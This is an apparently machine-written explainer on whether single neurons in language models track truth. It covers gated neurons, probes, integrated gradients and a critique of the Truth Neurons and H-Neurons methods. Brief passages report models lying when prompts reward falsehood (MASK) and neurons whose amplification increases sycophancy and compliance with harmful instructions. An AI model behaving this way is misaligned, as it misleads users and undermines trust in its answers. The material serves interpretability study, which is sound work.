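# Truth Neurons: Whether Individual Neurons in Language Models Track Truth Across Subjects

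## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would it take for one to track truth?

A truth neuron is a unit inside a language model, identified because its activity favours correct answers over incorrect ones. The name comes from *Truth Neurons*, in which Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported such units in six open models and argued that these neurons work whatever the subject of the question. Later that year, in *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts a false answer.

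Checking a model's answer normally means looking it up or running more models. If the activations of a few dozen neurons differed reliably between true and false statements, a developer could use them to check an answer while the model was still writing it, and might even make the model more accurate by increasing those activations.

Other studies complicate this picture. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons that predict false answers, but many other neurons are near-substitutes for them. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) found that random neurons are competitive with chosen ones once the sets are large enough. Some of this disagreement is about data, and some comes from researchers using "neuron", "truth" and "track" to mean different things.

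### From text to a prediction

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts a high probability on "Louisiana" and a low one on "banana". To produce a whole answer, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

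The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "capital" can reflect an earlier "Australia". Then a feed-forward network, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately.

Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and researchers call the running total at a token the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the stream x:

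x ← x + attention(all tokens so far)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The prediction depends only on the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, so any information the model uses about Australia and capitals must reach that position.

### What one neuron does

A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons in each, or 348,160 in all. Li and colleagues also count units in attention layers, so their totals include units that this definition excludes. At each token, a neuron's activation is a single number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. It also describes how many researchers had given up on neurons as units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. People connect this with superposition, the idea that a network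 holds more concepts than it has neurons.

Most of the open models in this literature use gated neurons. Shazeer brought the design into language models of this type in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families took it up. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out. Two of them read from the stream and give two numbers, gate_j and up_j, for neuron j. The third, w_j, is the neuron's output vector. The activation is

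z_j = SiLU(gate_j) × up_j, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)),

and the neuron adds z_j w_j to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer's whole output is the sum of these contributions. SiLU is a smooth switch: it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to a little below zero. Gemma models use a similar curve called GELU.

After training, w_j is fixed and only z_j varies from token to token. A neuron can therefore directly change the stream only by adding a positive or negative multiple of w_j.

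In a toy model, the stream has two numbers instead of thousands, and the last layer has two neurons. The model is asked for the capital of Australia. Before the feed-forward step, the stream at the last token is (1.0, 0.5).

| | gate | up | SiLU(gate) | activation z | output vector w | contribution z × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 | (1, 0) | (2.64, 0) |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | (−1, 2) | (−0.54, 1.08) |

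Adding both contributions gives (3.10, 1.58). Suppose the first number is the score for "Canberra", the second is the score for "Sydney", and the model has no other tokens. It converts scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, which gives "Canberra" a probability of 82%. Suppressing neuron 1 means setting its activation to zero while the model runs. The stream then becomes (0.46, 1.58), the probability of "Canberra" drops to 25%, and the model answers "Sydney".

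Neuron 2 also shows why "the neuron fires" is ambiguous. Its gate and up values are both negative, so their product, the activation, is positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that a gated neuron has four possible sign combinations, which can have quite different functions. A study that records only the size of a neuron's activation, not its sign, can treat opposite effects as the same.

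Neuron 1 raises the probability of the correct answer, and removing it makes the answer wrong. This doesn't show that the neuron tracks truth, because the arithmetic would be the same if it only pushed towards the word "Canberra", which happens to be correct here. A neuron like that would make the answer worse if the same model were asked for Australia's largest city.

### True, correct, honest, confident

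Five notions turn up in this literature, often in place of one another.

Truth is a property of statements, and a statement can be true without any model being involved. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) takes the minimal view that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and that view is enough here.

A correct answer is one that a grader marks as matching a reference, and grading methods differ. Cavus and colleagues search for the reference answer in the model's reply, ignoring case and punctuation, and count refusals as incorrect. Derogar Odolou and colleagues set refusals aside, and on some question sets they have a second language model judge any reply that fails the search. Li and colleagues have the model choose between options A and B, so the "correct answer" is a letter. These choices affect borderline cases. For example, a model asked where Australia's parliament sits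 could truthfully reply "on Capital Hill", but a program searching for "Canberra" would mark it wrong.

A model is honest when its output matches what it internally represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by asking a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, treating the consistent answer as its belief, and then asking again in a setting that rewards a false statement. If the model contradicts its belief, the answer counts as a lie. This comparison doesn't use the actual facts, so a model with wrong beliefs can score as perfectly honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), a clear sign that accuracy and honesty are separate.

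The method relies on behaviour, though, which is an indirect guide to what a model represents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. A neuron that reliably tracked the model's own assessment would let them tell. It would differ from a neuron that tracks truth, because it would respond to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in any model that had learned this error.

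Confidence usually means the probability a model gives to its answer, and it is a useful but imperfect guide to correctness. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted false answers from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by whether the model could produce the right answer under a plain prompt and by how certain it was of the wrong one. In 9% to 43% of cases, the model was confident in its false answer even though it could produce the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that correct answers also vary widely in certainty.

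Hallucination has no single definition. Simhi and colleagues use the term for any factually incorrect output. Gao and colleagues include output that is plausible but unsupported by evidence, which, read strictly, would include a guess that happens to be correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the typical case as a plausible false statement that comes from guessing when uncertain. Ren and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from lies, because a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says. Most neuron studies cannot make this distinction because they label answers by comparing them with a reference, without assessing what the model believes.

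The capital question shows how the notions come apart:

| What the model represents as true | What it answers | True and correct? | Honest? | Confident? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra", at 95% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Canberra | "Canberra", at 40% | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sydney | "Sydney", at 90% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Canberra | "Sydney", at 90%, under pressure from the prompt | no | no | yes | depends on the definition |

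A neuron active in the first two rows and inactive in the last two would be consistent with tracking truth. One inactive only in the second row would be consistent with tracking confidence, and one inactive only in the last row with tracking honesty. If the question set mostly contained cases like the first and third rows, honesty and confidence would hardly vary, so a researcher could not rule out that the neuron also responded to them.

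### Five tests

The claim that a neuron tracks truth can mean any of the following, from the least demanding to the most.

1. Prediction: its activity predicts whether a statement or answer is true.
2. Control: changing its activity changes whether the model's answers are true.
3. Specificity: it does this for truth, and not for something that usually goes along with truth.
4. Breadth: it does so in every subject.
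5. Uniqueness: no other set of neurons would do as well.

Philosophers proposed part of this list before the neuron studies did. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before they call a state belief-like. Prediction, control and breadth closely resemble these criteria.

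Prediction is the easiest to check, and the usual tool is a probe: a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as true or false, from a model's internal activity. With k neurons as input, a common kind of probe computes

estimated probability of "true" = sigmoid(b + v_1 z_1 + … + v_k z_k),

where sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training on labelled examples sets b and the weights v. The probe never receives the text, only the activations. If it does well on new examples, the activations carry information about the label. Belinkov cautions in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that the score depends on the choice of probe and of examples as well as on the model.

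Researchers often report the score as an AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three true answers, and 0.5 and 0.1 on two false ones. The true answer has the higher activation in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Cavus and colleagues' detectors of false answers scored between 0.61 and 0.97, depending on the model and the question set.

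Testing whether a neuron controls a model's answers requires an intervention. A researcher suppresses the neuron, or amplifies it by multiplying its activation, and counts how many answers change. The minimum comparison is to do the same to randomly chosen neurons, because any kind of damage can reduce a model's accuracy. Even a clear drop relative to random neurons isn't conclusive, because interfering with a neuron that helped the model parse questions or stick to the answer format would also produce one. It would be better evidence if amplifying the neuron made the model accept false statements and suppressing it made the model reject true ones.

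A neuron can predict truth without controlling the model's answers. The title of *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes this case. The reverse is also possible, since a neuron with the same activation on every question predicts nothing, but the model may still need it.

Specificity is harder. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that researchers need statements whose truth is settled to train or test a probe, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. In earlier work, they found that existing probes had learned to detect a property of this kind rather than truth. The probes scored over 80% on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences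 such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

A truth neuron has breadth, or is subject-independent, if it tracks truth across subjects such as geography, medicine and law, and not only on new questions from the same field. It must also do so with the same sign in every subject. A neuron fails if its high activation goes with true statements about cities but false statements about drugs, even though a probe fitted to each subject separately would do well on both. A model with no subject-independent truth neuron could still track truth by using different neurons for different subjects.

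Uniqueness matters to anyone who wants to say where a model represents truth, or to edit it there, though a developer who only wants a detector can ignore it. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together, a method that looks for the smallest useful set will keep one and drop the other more or less by accident, and the one it keeps is no more "the" truth neuron than the one it drops.

### A neuron that passes two tests and fails the next

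A hypothetical "familiarity neuron" has an activation of 2.0 when the model's answer often appears in print alongside the subject of the question, and 0.5 otherwise. Its activation does not depend on whether the answer is true.

Suppose we test the model on ordinary trivia, where familiar answers are usually right, and find that 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones are familiar. The neuron's average activation is then 1.85 on correct answers (0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5) and 0.80 on incorrect ones. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, there is a 72% chance that only the correct answer is familiar and a 26% chance that the two activations tie. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.85, so the neuron passes the prediction test.

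Suppose also that the neuron's output vector pushes the residual stream towards the familiar answer. That answer is usually right, so suppressing the neuron lowers accuracy. Suppressing a random neuron has little effect, so this neuron passes the control test.

The way to catch it is to vary truth and familiarity separately:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.5 |

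Within each row, whether the answer is true makes no difference. When the popular answer is wrong, suppressing the neuron even raises accuracy instead of lowering it, because it weakens the model's tendency to give that answer.

A neuron that responds to familiarity would probably pass the breadth test too. Familiar answers tend to be right in both geography and medicine, so the neuron could look fully independent of subject. Passing a later test among the five does not imply passing the earlier ones, so a neuron that works across many subjects still has to be checked for specificity.

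Gao and colleagues found a similar case in practice. The neurons they identified predict false answers, but amplifying them also made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's unfounded objections and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply, and that false answers are one result of it.

### The question sets

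Which tests a study can run depends a good deal on its questions. Six sets come up repeatedly.

- TruthfulQA, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer falsely because of a misconception.
- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 question–answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- NQ-Open consists of real Google queries with answers of at most five tokens; *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) made it from the older Natural Questions set by removing the documents that contained the answers.
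- BioASQ has biomedical questions.
- MMLU tests factual knowledge in 57 subjects.
- CounterFact groups facts by the type of relation they state, such as a country and its capital.

TriviaQA and NQ-Open both cover general knowledge, and Gao and colleagues treat both as familiar material because they derive from Wikipedia. If neurons carry over from one to the other, that is only weak evidence that they work across subjects. Carrying over to BioASQ, which covers biomedicine, is stronger evidence. TruthfulQA would be the hardest of these sets for a neuron that tracks familiarity rather than truth, because it is built around questions to which a widely held answer is false.

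## How are truth neurons found by comparing right and wrong answers?

To find truth neurons, Li and colleagues searched for units that raise the probability of a correct answer and lower that of an incorrect one. They searched both attention and feed-forward layers, and their counts do not distinguish between units in the two types of layer.

### One prompt, two options

The questions come from a version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A system message tells the model to answer truthfully. The prompt then gives the question and the two answers, labelled A and B in random order, and asks for only the letter of the correct answer.

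Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", with "Sydney" as option A and "Canberra" as option B. The model might put a probability of 0.55 on "B", 0.05 on "b", 0.30 on "A" and 0.02 on "a", with the remaining 0.08 spread over the other tokens. Li and colleagues noticed that models often swap upper and lower case, so they add the probabilities of each letter's two forms. This gives 0.60 for the correct answer and 0.32 for the incorrect one.

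The answers appear in random order to cancel out letter preferences. A neuron that pushes towards "A" regardless of the answers will help on about half of the questions and hurt on the other half.

Li and colleagues avoided the older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because a model can do well on it without reading the questions. Each question had one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, which were often paraphrases of each other. For example, a question about swallowed chewing gum might have the options "it stays in your stomach for seven years", "your body needs seven years to digest it", "it sits in your gut for years" and "it passes through you". Only one option can be correct and the first three agree with each other, so the answer has to be the fourth. Li and colleagues explain their choice by noting that a simple decision tree using tricks like this could in theory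 score 79.6% with the questions hidden.

The replacement comes from *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by Evans, Chua and Lin. For each question, they chose by hand one incorrect answer that expressed the misconception the question was about and, where possible, was close to the correct answer in length and format. They also argued that models had probably not exploited the old flaw much, partly because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with five or six. But guessing also scores higher with two options (50%, against 17% to 20% with five or six), which weakens this evidence.

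The new version still has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it was right on 83% of examples held back from training. A model trained for this purpose can learn cues that an ordinary model ignores, and the six models in *Truth Neurons* scored only 51% to 66%, so they were not making full use of these cues. But the cues run through the whole dataset, so a neuron that responds to the style of correct answers, such as a cautious or debunking tone, could pass every step of the selection.

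### Integrated gradients

The next step is to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of each answer. The slope, meaning how fast the probability changes when the neuron's activation rises a little, can underestimate this contribution because probabilities level off. If a neuron has already pushed an answer close to certainty, a little more activation changes the probability very little, so the slope is close to zero despite the neuron's large contribution.

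Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by starting from a baseline and adding up the slopes along the whole way to the actual value. They called the method integrated gradients and used it to divide credit among a network's inputs, such as pixels or words. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to neurons, and Li and colleagues follow them. For a neuron with activation z, a baseline activation z₀ and an answer with probability P,

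attribution = (z − z₀) × (average slope of P between z₀ and z).

In practice a program measures the slope at m evenly spaced points and averages those:

attribution ≈ (z − z₀)/m × sum of the slopes at z₀ + (k/m)(z − z₀), for k = 1 to m.

Take a neuron whose activation goes from 0 to 2, and suppose that the correct answer's probability is the logistic function of that activation, P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With four steps, the calculation uses these values:

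| Activation | Probability of the correct answer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.149 |
| 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.105 |

The slopes add up to 0.686, and multiplying by 2/4 gives an attribution of 0.343. The exact value is 0.381, the rise in probability from 0.500 at the baseline to 0.881. Four steps give too low a value because they miss the steepest part of the curve, right next to zero. Twenty steps, the number Li and colleagues used, give 0.373. Using only the slope at the end point would give 2 × 0.105 = 0.210. For a neuron with an activation of 6, the same method would give 0.015, while the true contribution is 0.498.

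The exact attribution equals the change in probability because of a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, which means that when several inputs move together, their attributions add up to the total change in the output. They suggest checking this sum and taking more steps if it is off. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the total change, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Twenty steps is therefore at the bottom of the range, and Li and colleagues do not report checking the sum.

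The baseline matters more than the number of steps. Dai and colleagues start every neuron at zero, while Li and colleagues start each neuron at its activation on a "baseline input" that they don't specify. In the example above, a baseline activation of 1 would reduce the exact attribution from 0.381 to 0.150. A baseline of 3 would change it to −0.072, and the neuron would count as working against the correct answer. Without knowing that input, another team can't reproduce the selection exactly.

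Still, attribution is a much better guide than activity. When Dai and colleagues suppressed neurons chosen by attribution, the probability of the correct fact fell by 29% on average. It fell by 1.5% when they suppressed neurons chosen for their high activations. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found the same kind of gap in modern models, treating each row of a weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers as a unit. In Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed the 30% of units that each method ranked as least important. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 98 when they ranked units by integrated gradients, compared with about 140,000 when they ranked them by average activation.

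Integrated gradients is no longer the best attribution method, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it is noisy on deep models. They compared it with RelP, a newer method that replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with straight-line approximations before computing slopes. On a test of subject–verb agreement, RelP found better sets of units in almost all settings and needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten. Nobody seems to have rerun the truth-neuron search with RelP.

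### Correct minus incorrect

Each unit now has two attributions per question, one for the correct answer and one for the incorrect answer. Li and colleagues subtract the second from the first and call the difference D. They distinguish four cases by sign, which look like this with made-up numbers:

| Attribution to the correct answer | Attribution to the incorrect answer | D | Reading in *Truth Neurons* |
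|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 | supports both answers; the sizes decide |
| −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.40 | supports untruthful answers |
| +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 | the clearest sign of a truth neuron |
| −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.20 | works against both answers; the sizes decide |

The subtraction is meant to remove neurons that support any answer at all, but with only two options it does less than it seems to, for a reason Li and colleagues do not discuss. If the model puts nearly all its probability on the two letters, whatever one option gains the other must lose, so the subtraction mostly doubles one number. In the logistic example, the correct answer gets 0.381, the incorrect one gets −0.381, and D is 0.762.

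The two same-sign cases arise only when probability moves between the letters and everything else the model might have written. Suppose that without a certain neuron the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.30 and the incorrect letter 0.20, and that with the neuron it gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The neuron raises the probability that the model replies with a letter from 0.50 to 1, but the odds between the two letters stay at 3 to 2. Yet its attributions are +0.30 and +0.20, as in the first row of the table, and its D is positive.

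That would be harmless if D came out negative just as often, but another step prevents this. Li and colleagues discard every question the model answers incorrectly, on the grounds that a model without the relevant knowledge can't show how it handles truth. On the questions that remain, the correct letter is always ahead. A neuron that simply gets the model to answer with a letter, in proportion to the odds it already had, will therefore have a positive D on every one of them. (The same filter makes the correct answer identical to the answer the model prefers, which leaves open whether D measures truth or confidence.)

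### From many units to a few dozen

Li and colleagues then narrow the list with two thresholds. For each question, they find the highest-scoring unit of each type (for example, one type of attention unit) across all layers, and keep only the units of that type that score at least t% of that maximum. Then they keep the units that pass on at least 40% of the questions. They describe the scores being compared sometimes as attribution differences and sometimes as activations. They probably mean attributions, since the method they adapted uses those and their appendix explains the choice of t by the differing scale of attributions.

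Here is how it would work with five questions and t set to 20%:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest D of any unit | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | | |
| Cut-off at 20% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | | |
| Unit P | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 1 of 5 |
| Unit Q | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.026 | 3 of 5 |

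Unit P has the higher average, but nearly all of it comes from one question, so it looks like a unit for one particular fact and the rule excludes it. The rule keeps Unit Q, even though Q pushed towards the incorrect answer on the third question. The rule favours units that have a small effect on many questions.

Dai and colleagues invented this two-stage filter to find the neurons behind a single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They wrote the fact in several different ways and kept the neurons that most of the phrasings shared. Because the phrasings had little in common except the fact, neurons for grammar or particular words tended to drop out. Li and colleagues instead apply the filter to different questions in one fixed format. If their idea is right, the questions share the property that one answer is true. But they also share the instruction, the letters, the layout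 and whatever stylistic cues separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so the filter no longer removes neurons for wording and format as it was meant to.

In the last step, Li and colleagues use a one-sided t-test to check whether each unit's average D is reliably above zero, given how much D varies from question to question. With a hundred candidates and the usual 5% criterion, about five would pass by luck even if none had a real effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the criterion by the number of tests, so each of a hundred candidates must meet a 0.05% criterion.

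They also split the data in two, applying the thresholds to one half and the t-tests to the other. This avoids double-dipping, which means picking units because they scored well on certain questions and then presenting the same scores as evidence. A unit that did well on the first half by luck will probably fail on the second. But the split can't remove confounds that both halves share. A letter-format neuron, or one that responds to a debunking tone, would have a positive D in both. Rejecting the hypothesis that D averages zero shows that a unit reliably pushes towards the correct letter in this setting. Li and colleagues go further and take it as a sign that the unit encodes truthfulness.

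### What suppression does to accuracy

To test whether the models depend on these units, Li and colleagues suppressed them and gave the models the TruthfulQA questions again. They ran each condition ten times, shuffling the answer options each time. As a control, they suppressed the same number of units chosen uniformly at random.

| Model | Threshold t | Units suppressed | Normal accuracy | Random units suppressed | Truth neurons suppressed | Change (points) |
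|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 35 | 65.67% | 65.91% | 58.59% | −7.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 114 | 55.55% | 55.47% | 49.90% | −5.65 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 655 | 50.76% | 51.42% | 49.38% | −1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 37 | 62.15% | 62.10% | 43.31% | −18.84 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 17% | 181 | 58.06% | 58.46% | 50.04% | −8.02 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20% | 75 | 61.89% | 61.85% | 49.35% | −12.54 |

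Accuracy fell in all six models, and Li and colleagues report that every drop was statistically significant. Random units made almost no difference. The researchers also report that the effect was fairly even across TruthfulQA's categories and that accuracy mostly fell on TriviaQA and MMLU too.

Their summary gives average relative reductions of 10.49% for the two small models, 17.90% for the two medium ones and 17.13% for the two large ones. The small models' average fell from 60.6% to 54.2%, which is 6.4 percentage points, or about a tenth of the starting value. The medium and large models' averages fell by 10.1 and 10.3 points. The medium average combines the largest effect in the study, in Llama-3.1-8B, with the smallest, in OLMo-2-7B.

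The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 22.10%, again in relative terms. This measure also has a weakness, because the correct answer can lose probability without any change in the model's preference between the options. For example, if the probabilities of the two letters fall from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.45 and 0.30, the correct one loses a quarter of its probability but is still 1.5 times as likely as the other.

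### Accuracy near chance

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, and four of the six models score within a point of that after suppression. This could happen because they can no longer tell the true answer from the false one. It could also happen if they kept all their factual knowledge but started to answer "A" to everything, since the correct answer is option A about half the time. Li and colleagues chose t so that the models could still follow instructions, which makes malformed replies less likely, but a model that always answers "A" is still following the format. Counting how often each model chose each letter before and after suppression would show whether this happened, but *Truth Neurons* does not include these counts.

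OLMo-2-7B is at chance even before any neurons are suppressed. Keeping only correctly answered questions was supposed to select those where the model knows the answer, but for this model it keeps roughly half of the questions, as it would if the model were guessing blindly. If a model either knows the right answer or picks at random, Llama-3.1-8B would need to know 24% of the answers to score 62.15%, and about three in five of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. For OLMo-2-7B, 97% of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. The real figures are probably lower because TruthfulQA is designed to mislead, so a model may be right on many questions and confidently wrong on nearly as many, with little guessing. Li and colleagues don't mention asking each question with the answer options in both orders and keeping only those the model gets right twice, which would have removed many of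 the lucky guesses.

Letter preferences make the problem worse. In the extreme case, a model knows nothing and always answers "A", so the questions it gets right are exactly those where option A is correct. On these questions, any neuron that pushes towards "A" has a positive D, which the random order no longer cancels out after the filter. Such neurons would pass both thresholds and the t-test. Suppressing them might change the letter the model favours, but accuracy would stay around 50%. The OLMo-2-7B result looks a bit like this, since suppressing 655 units changed accuracy by 1.38 points, or about eleven questions out of 790. This is only a possibility, because the published results don't show which letters the model picked.

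The statistical test gives little reassurance about such a small change, because the ten repetitions differ only in the order of the options. The test shows that the fall is larger than the variation from reshuffling, but not how the result would vary with a different set of questions.

Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite problem, because its 43.31% is too low for guessing. A single pass of random answers to 790 questions would usually score within about 1.8 points of 50%, and this average over ten passes is almost 7 points below. A model that had only lost knowledge would score about 50%. Perhaps some replies were no longer "A" or "B" and were counted as wrong. A more interesting explanation is that the model lost whatever corrects popular misconceptions and began choosing them because they sound familiar. This would fit the truth-neuron idea, but it needs evidence that the valid replies favored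 the popular falsehood.

### Tuning the threshold

The threshold t ranges from 1% for Qwen2.5-3B to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues started at 20% and adjusted it by hand for each model until suppressing the units noticeably changed performance, while trying to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. So they chose the units partly by their effect on performance, which is the result the units were then supposed to explain. Splitting the data for the t-tests doesn't fix this, because the tuning happens outside the split. It would have been better to fix t using one set of questions and report the effect of suppression on another.

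Accuracy varied by about a point from one repetition to the next, so a search over several thresholds could easily find a fall of a point or two by luck. That casts doubt on OLMo-2-7B's result. But luck can't explain the falls of 18.84 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.54 in OLMo-2-13B, so those two models do depend on the selected units when they answer these questions.

Some fall in the probability of correct answers was close to guaranteed. If a unit's baseline activation is near zero, its attribution is roughly how much that probability would fall if one suppressed that unit alone. Li and colleagues picked units with large attributions, suppressed them together, and found that the probability fell. This mostly confirms that they computed the attributions properly, though the size of the fall is informative because the effects of many units need not add up.

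### Random neurons as a comparison

The random control is a weak comparison. Li and colleagues drew the control neurons uniformly from the whole model, so most of them will do very little on these questions. Truth neurons, in contrast, cluster in the middle and later layers and, by construction, strongly affect the output.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that removing selected units can easily do more damage than removing random ones, even when the selection has nothing to do with truth. They chose units in attention and feed-forward layers that were strongly active on all of four prompts, which covered general tasks, mathematics, code and several languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Li and colleagues used, this gave 90 units. Zeroing them left the model unable to do anything and cut its MMLU score from 71.3% to 0, while zeroing 90 random units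 left the score at 70.6%. Removing the 37 truth neurons does less damage, since the model could still answer questions without them, but the comparison with random units would look much the same.

A stricter control would draw random units from the same layers as the chosen ones. Eswar and colleagues did this in their work on refusals, and so did Cavus and colleagues, who also compared answers to the same questions before and after suppression. Matching the layers may not be enough, and the control units should also be about as active as the chosen ones. Ji and colleagues tried random sets that accounted for each unit's module, and these didn't reproduce the collapse either, so such a control would have made their 90 units look just as special.

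Comparing the chosen neurons with one random set isn't enough either. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of neurons that carry particular concepts, found that most random sets do little damage but a few happen to include neurons the model relies on, and the spread keeps growing as one draws more sets. The chosen neurons did more damage than all 320 random sets for only 8 of 16 concepts at the end of training. Li and colleagues don't say how many random sets they drew.

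Even a well-matched control doesn't show that the neurons matter specifically for truth. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picked the five attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that mattered most when the small model GPT-2 copied a sequence of words. On new examples, removing them did far more harm than removing random heads, including random heads from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The truth-neuron study has no comparison task of this kind. A suitable one would keep the two-option format but ask something that doesn't involve truth in the TruthfulQA sense, such as which of two words appears earlier in the prompt. If suppressing the neurons hurt performance on that task just as much,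 they would be helping the model choose between options in general.

Huang also points out that setting a unit to exactly zero can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state itself. Arora and colleagues mostly avoid this by setting units to their average activation over a dataset.

Li and colleagues only suppressed the truth neurons. Amplifying them would have been a sharper test, because damage can easily make a model less accurate but rarely makes it more accurate. When Dai and colleagues doubled the activations of their knowledge neurons, the probability of the correct fact rose by 31% on average. OLMo-2-7B would have been a good model for this test, because its normal accuracy of 50.76% left almost no room to get worse and plenty of room to improve.

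## How are neurons found that predict a false answer?

Gao and colleagues had a model answer questions in its own words and searched only its feed-forward layers for neurons that contribute a larger share of the computation when the answer is false. They call these H-neurons, where H stands for hallucination.

### Two thousand answers

The questions come from TriviaQA, where most answers are short. The model answers each question ten times, sampling tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the answers can differ. Gao and colleagues keep a question only if all ten answers are correct or all ten are wrong, and they exclude refusals such as "I don't know". They collect 1,000 questions of each kind.

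This filter removes most lucky answers. If a model gets a question right half the time, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering correctly all ten times, compared with a 60% chance if it gets the question right 95% of the time. But the filter doesn't require the ten wrong answers to match. A model passes whether it says "Sydney" ten times or names ten different towns, although the first looks like a settled error and the second like guessing.

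The filter probably also separates easy questions from hard ones, because the correct and incorrect answers come from different questions, whereas the truth-neuron study compared answers to the same question. The questions a model always gets wrong are presumably about more obscure people and places, so a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could look like one that responds to false answers.

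Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o marks the tokens that state the answer, such as "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney", to leave out words that carry no factual claim. In the notes to their code, Gao and colleagues report that training on these tokens gives better detection, though using the whole reply saves time and money.

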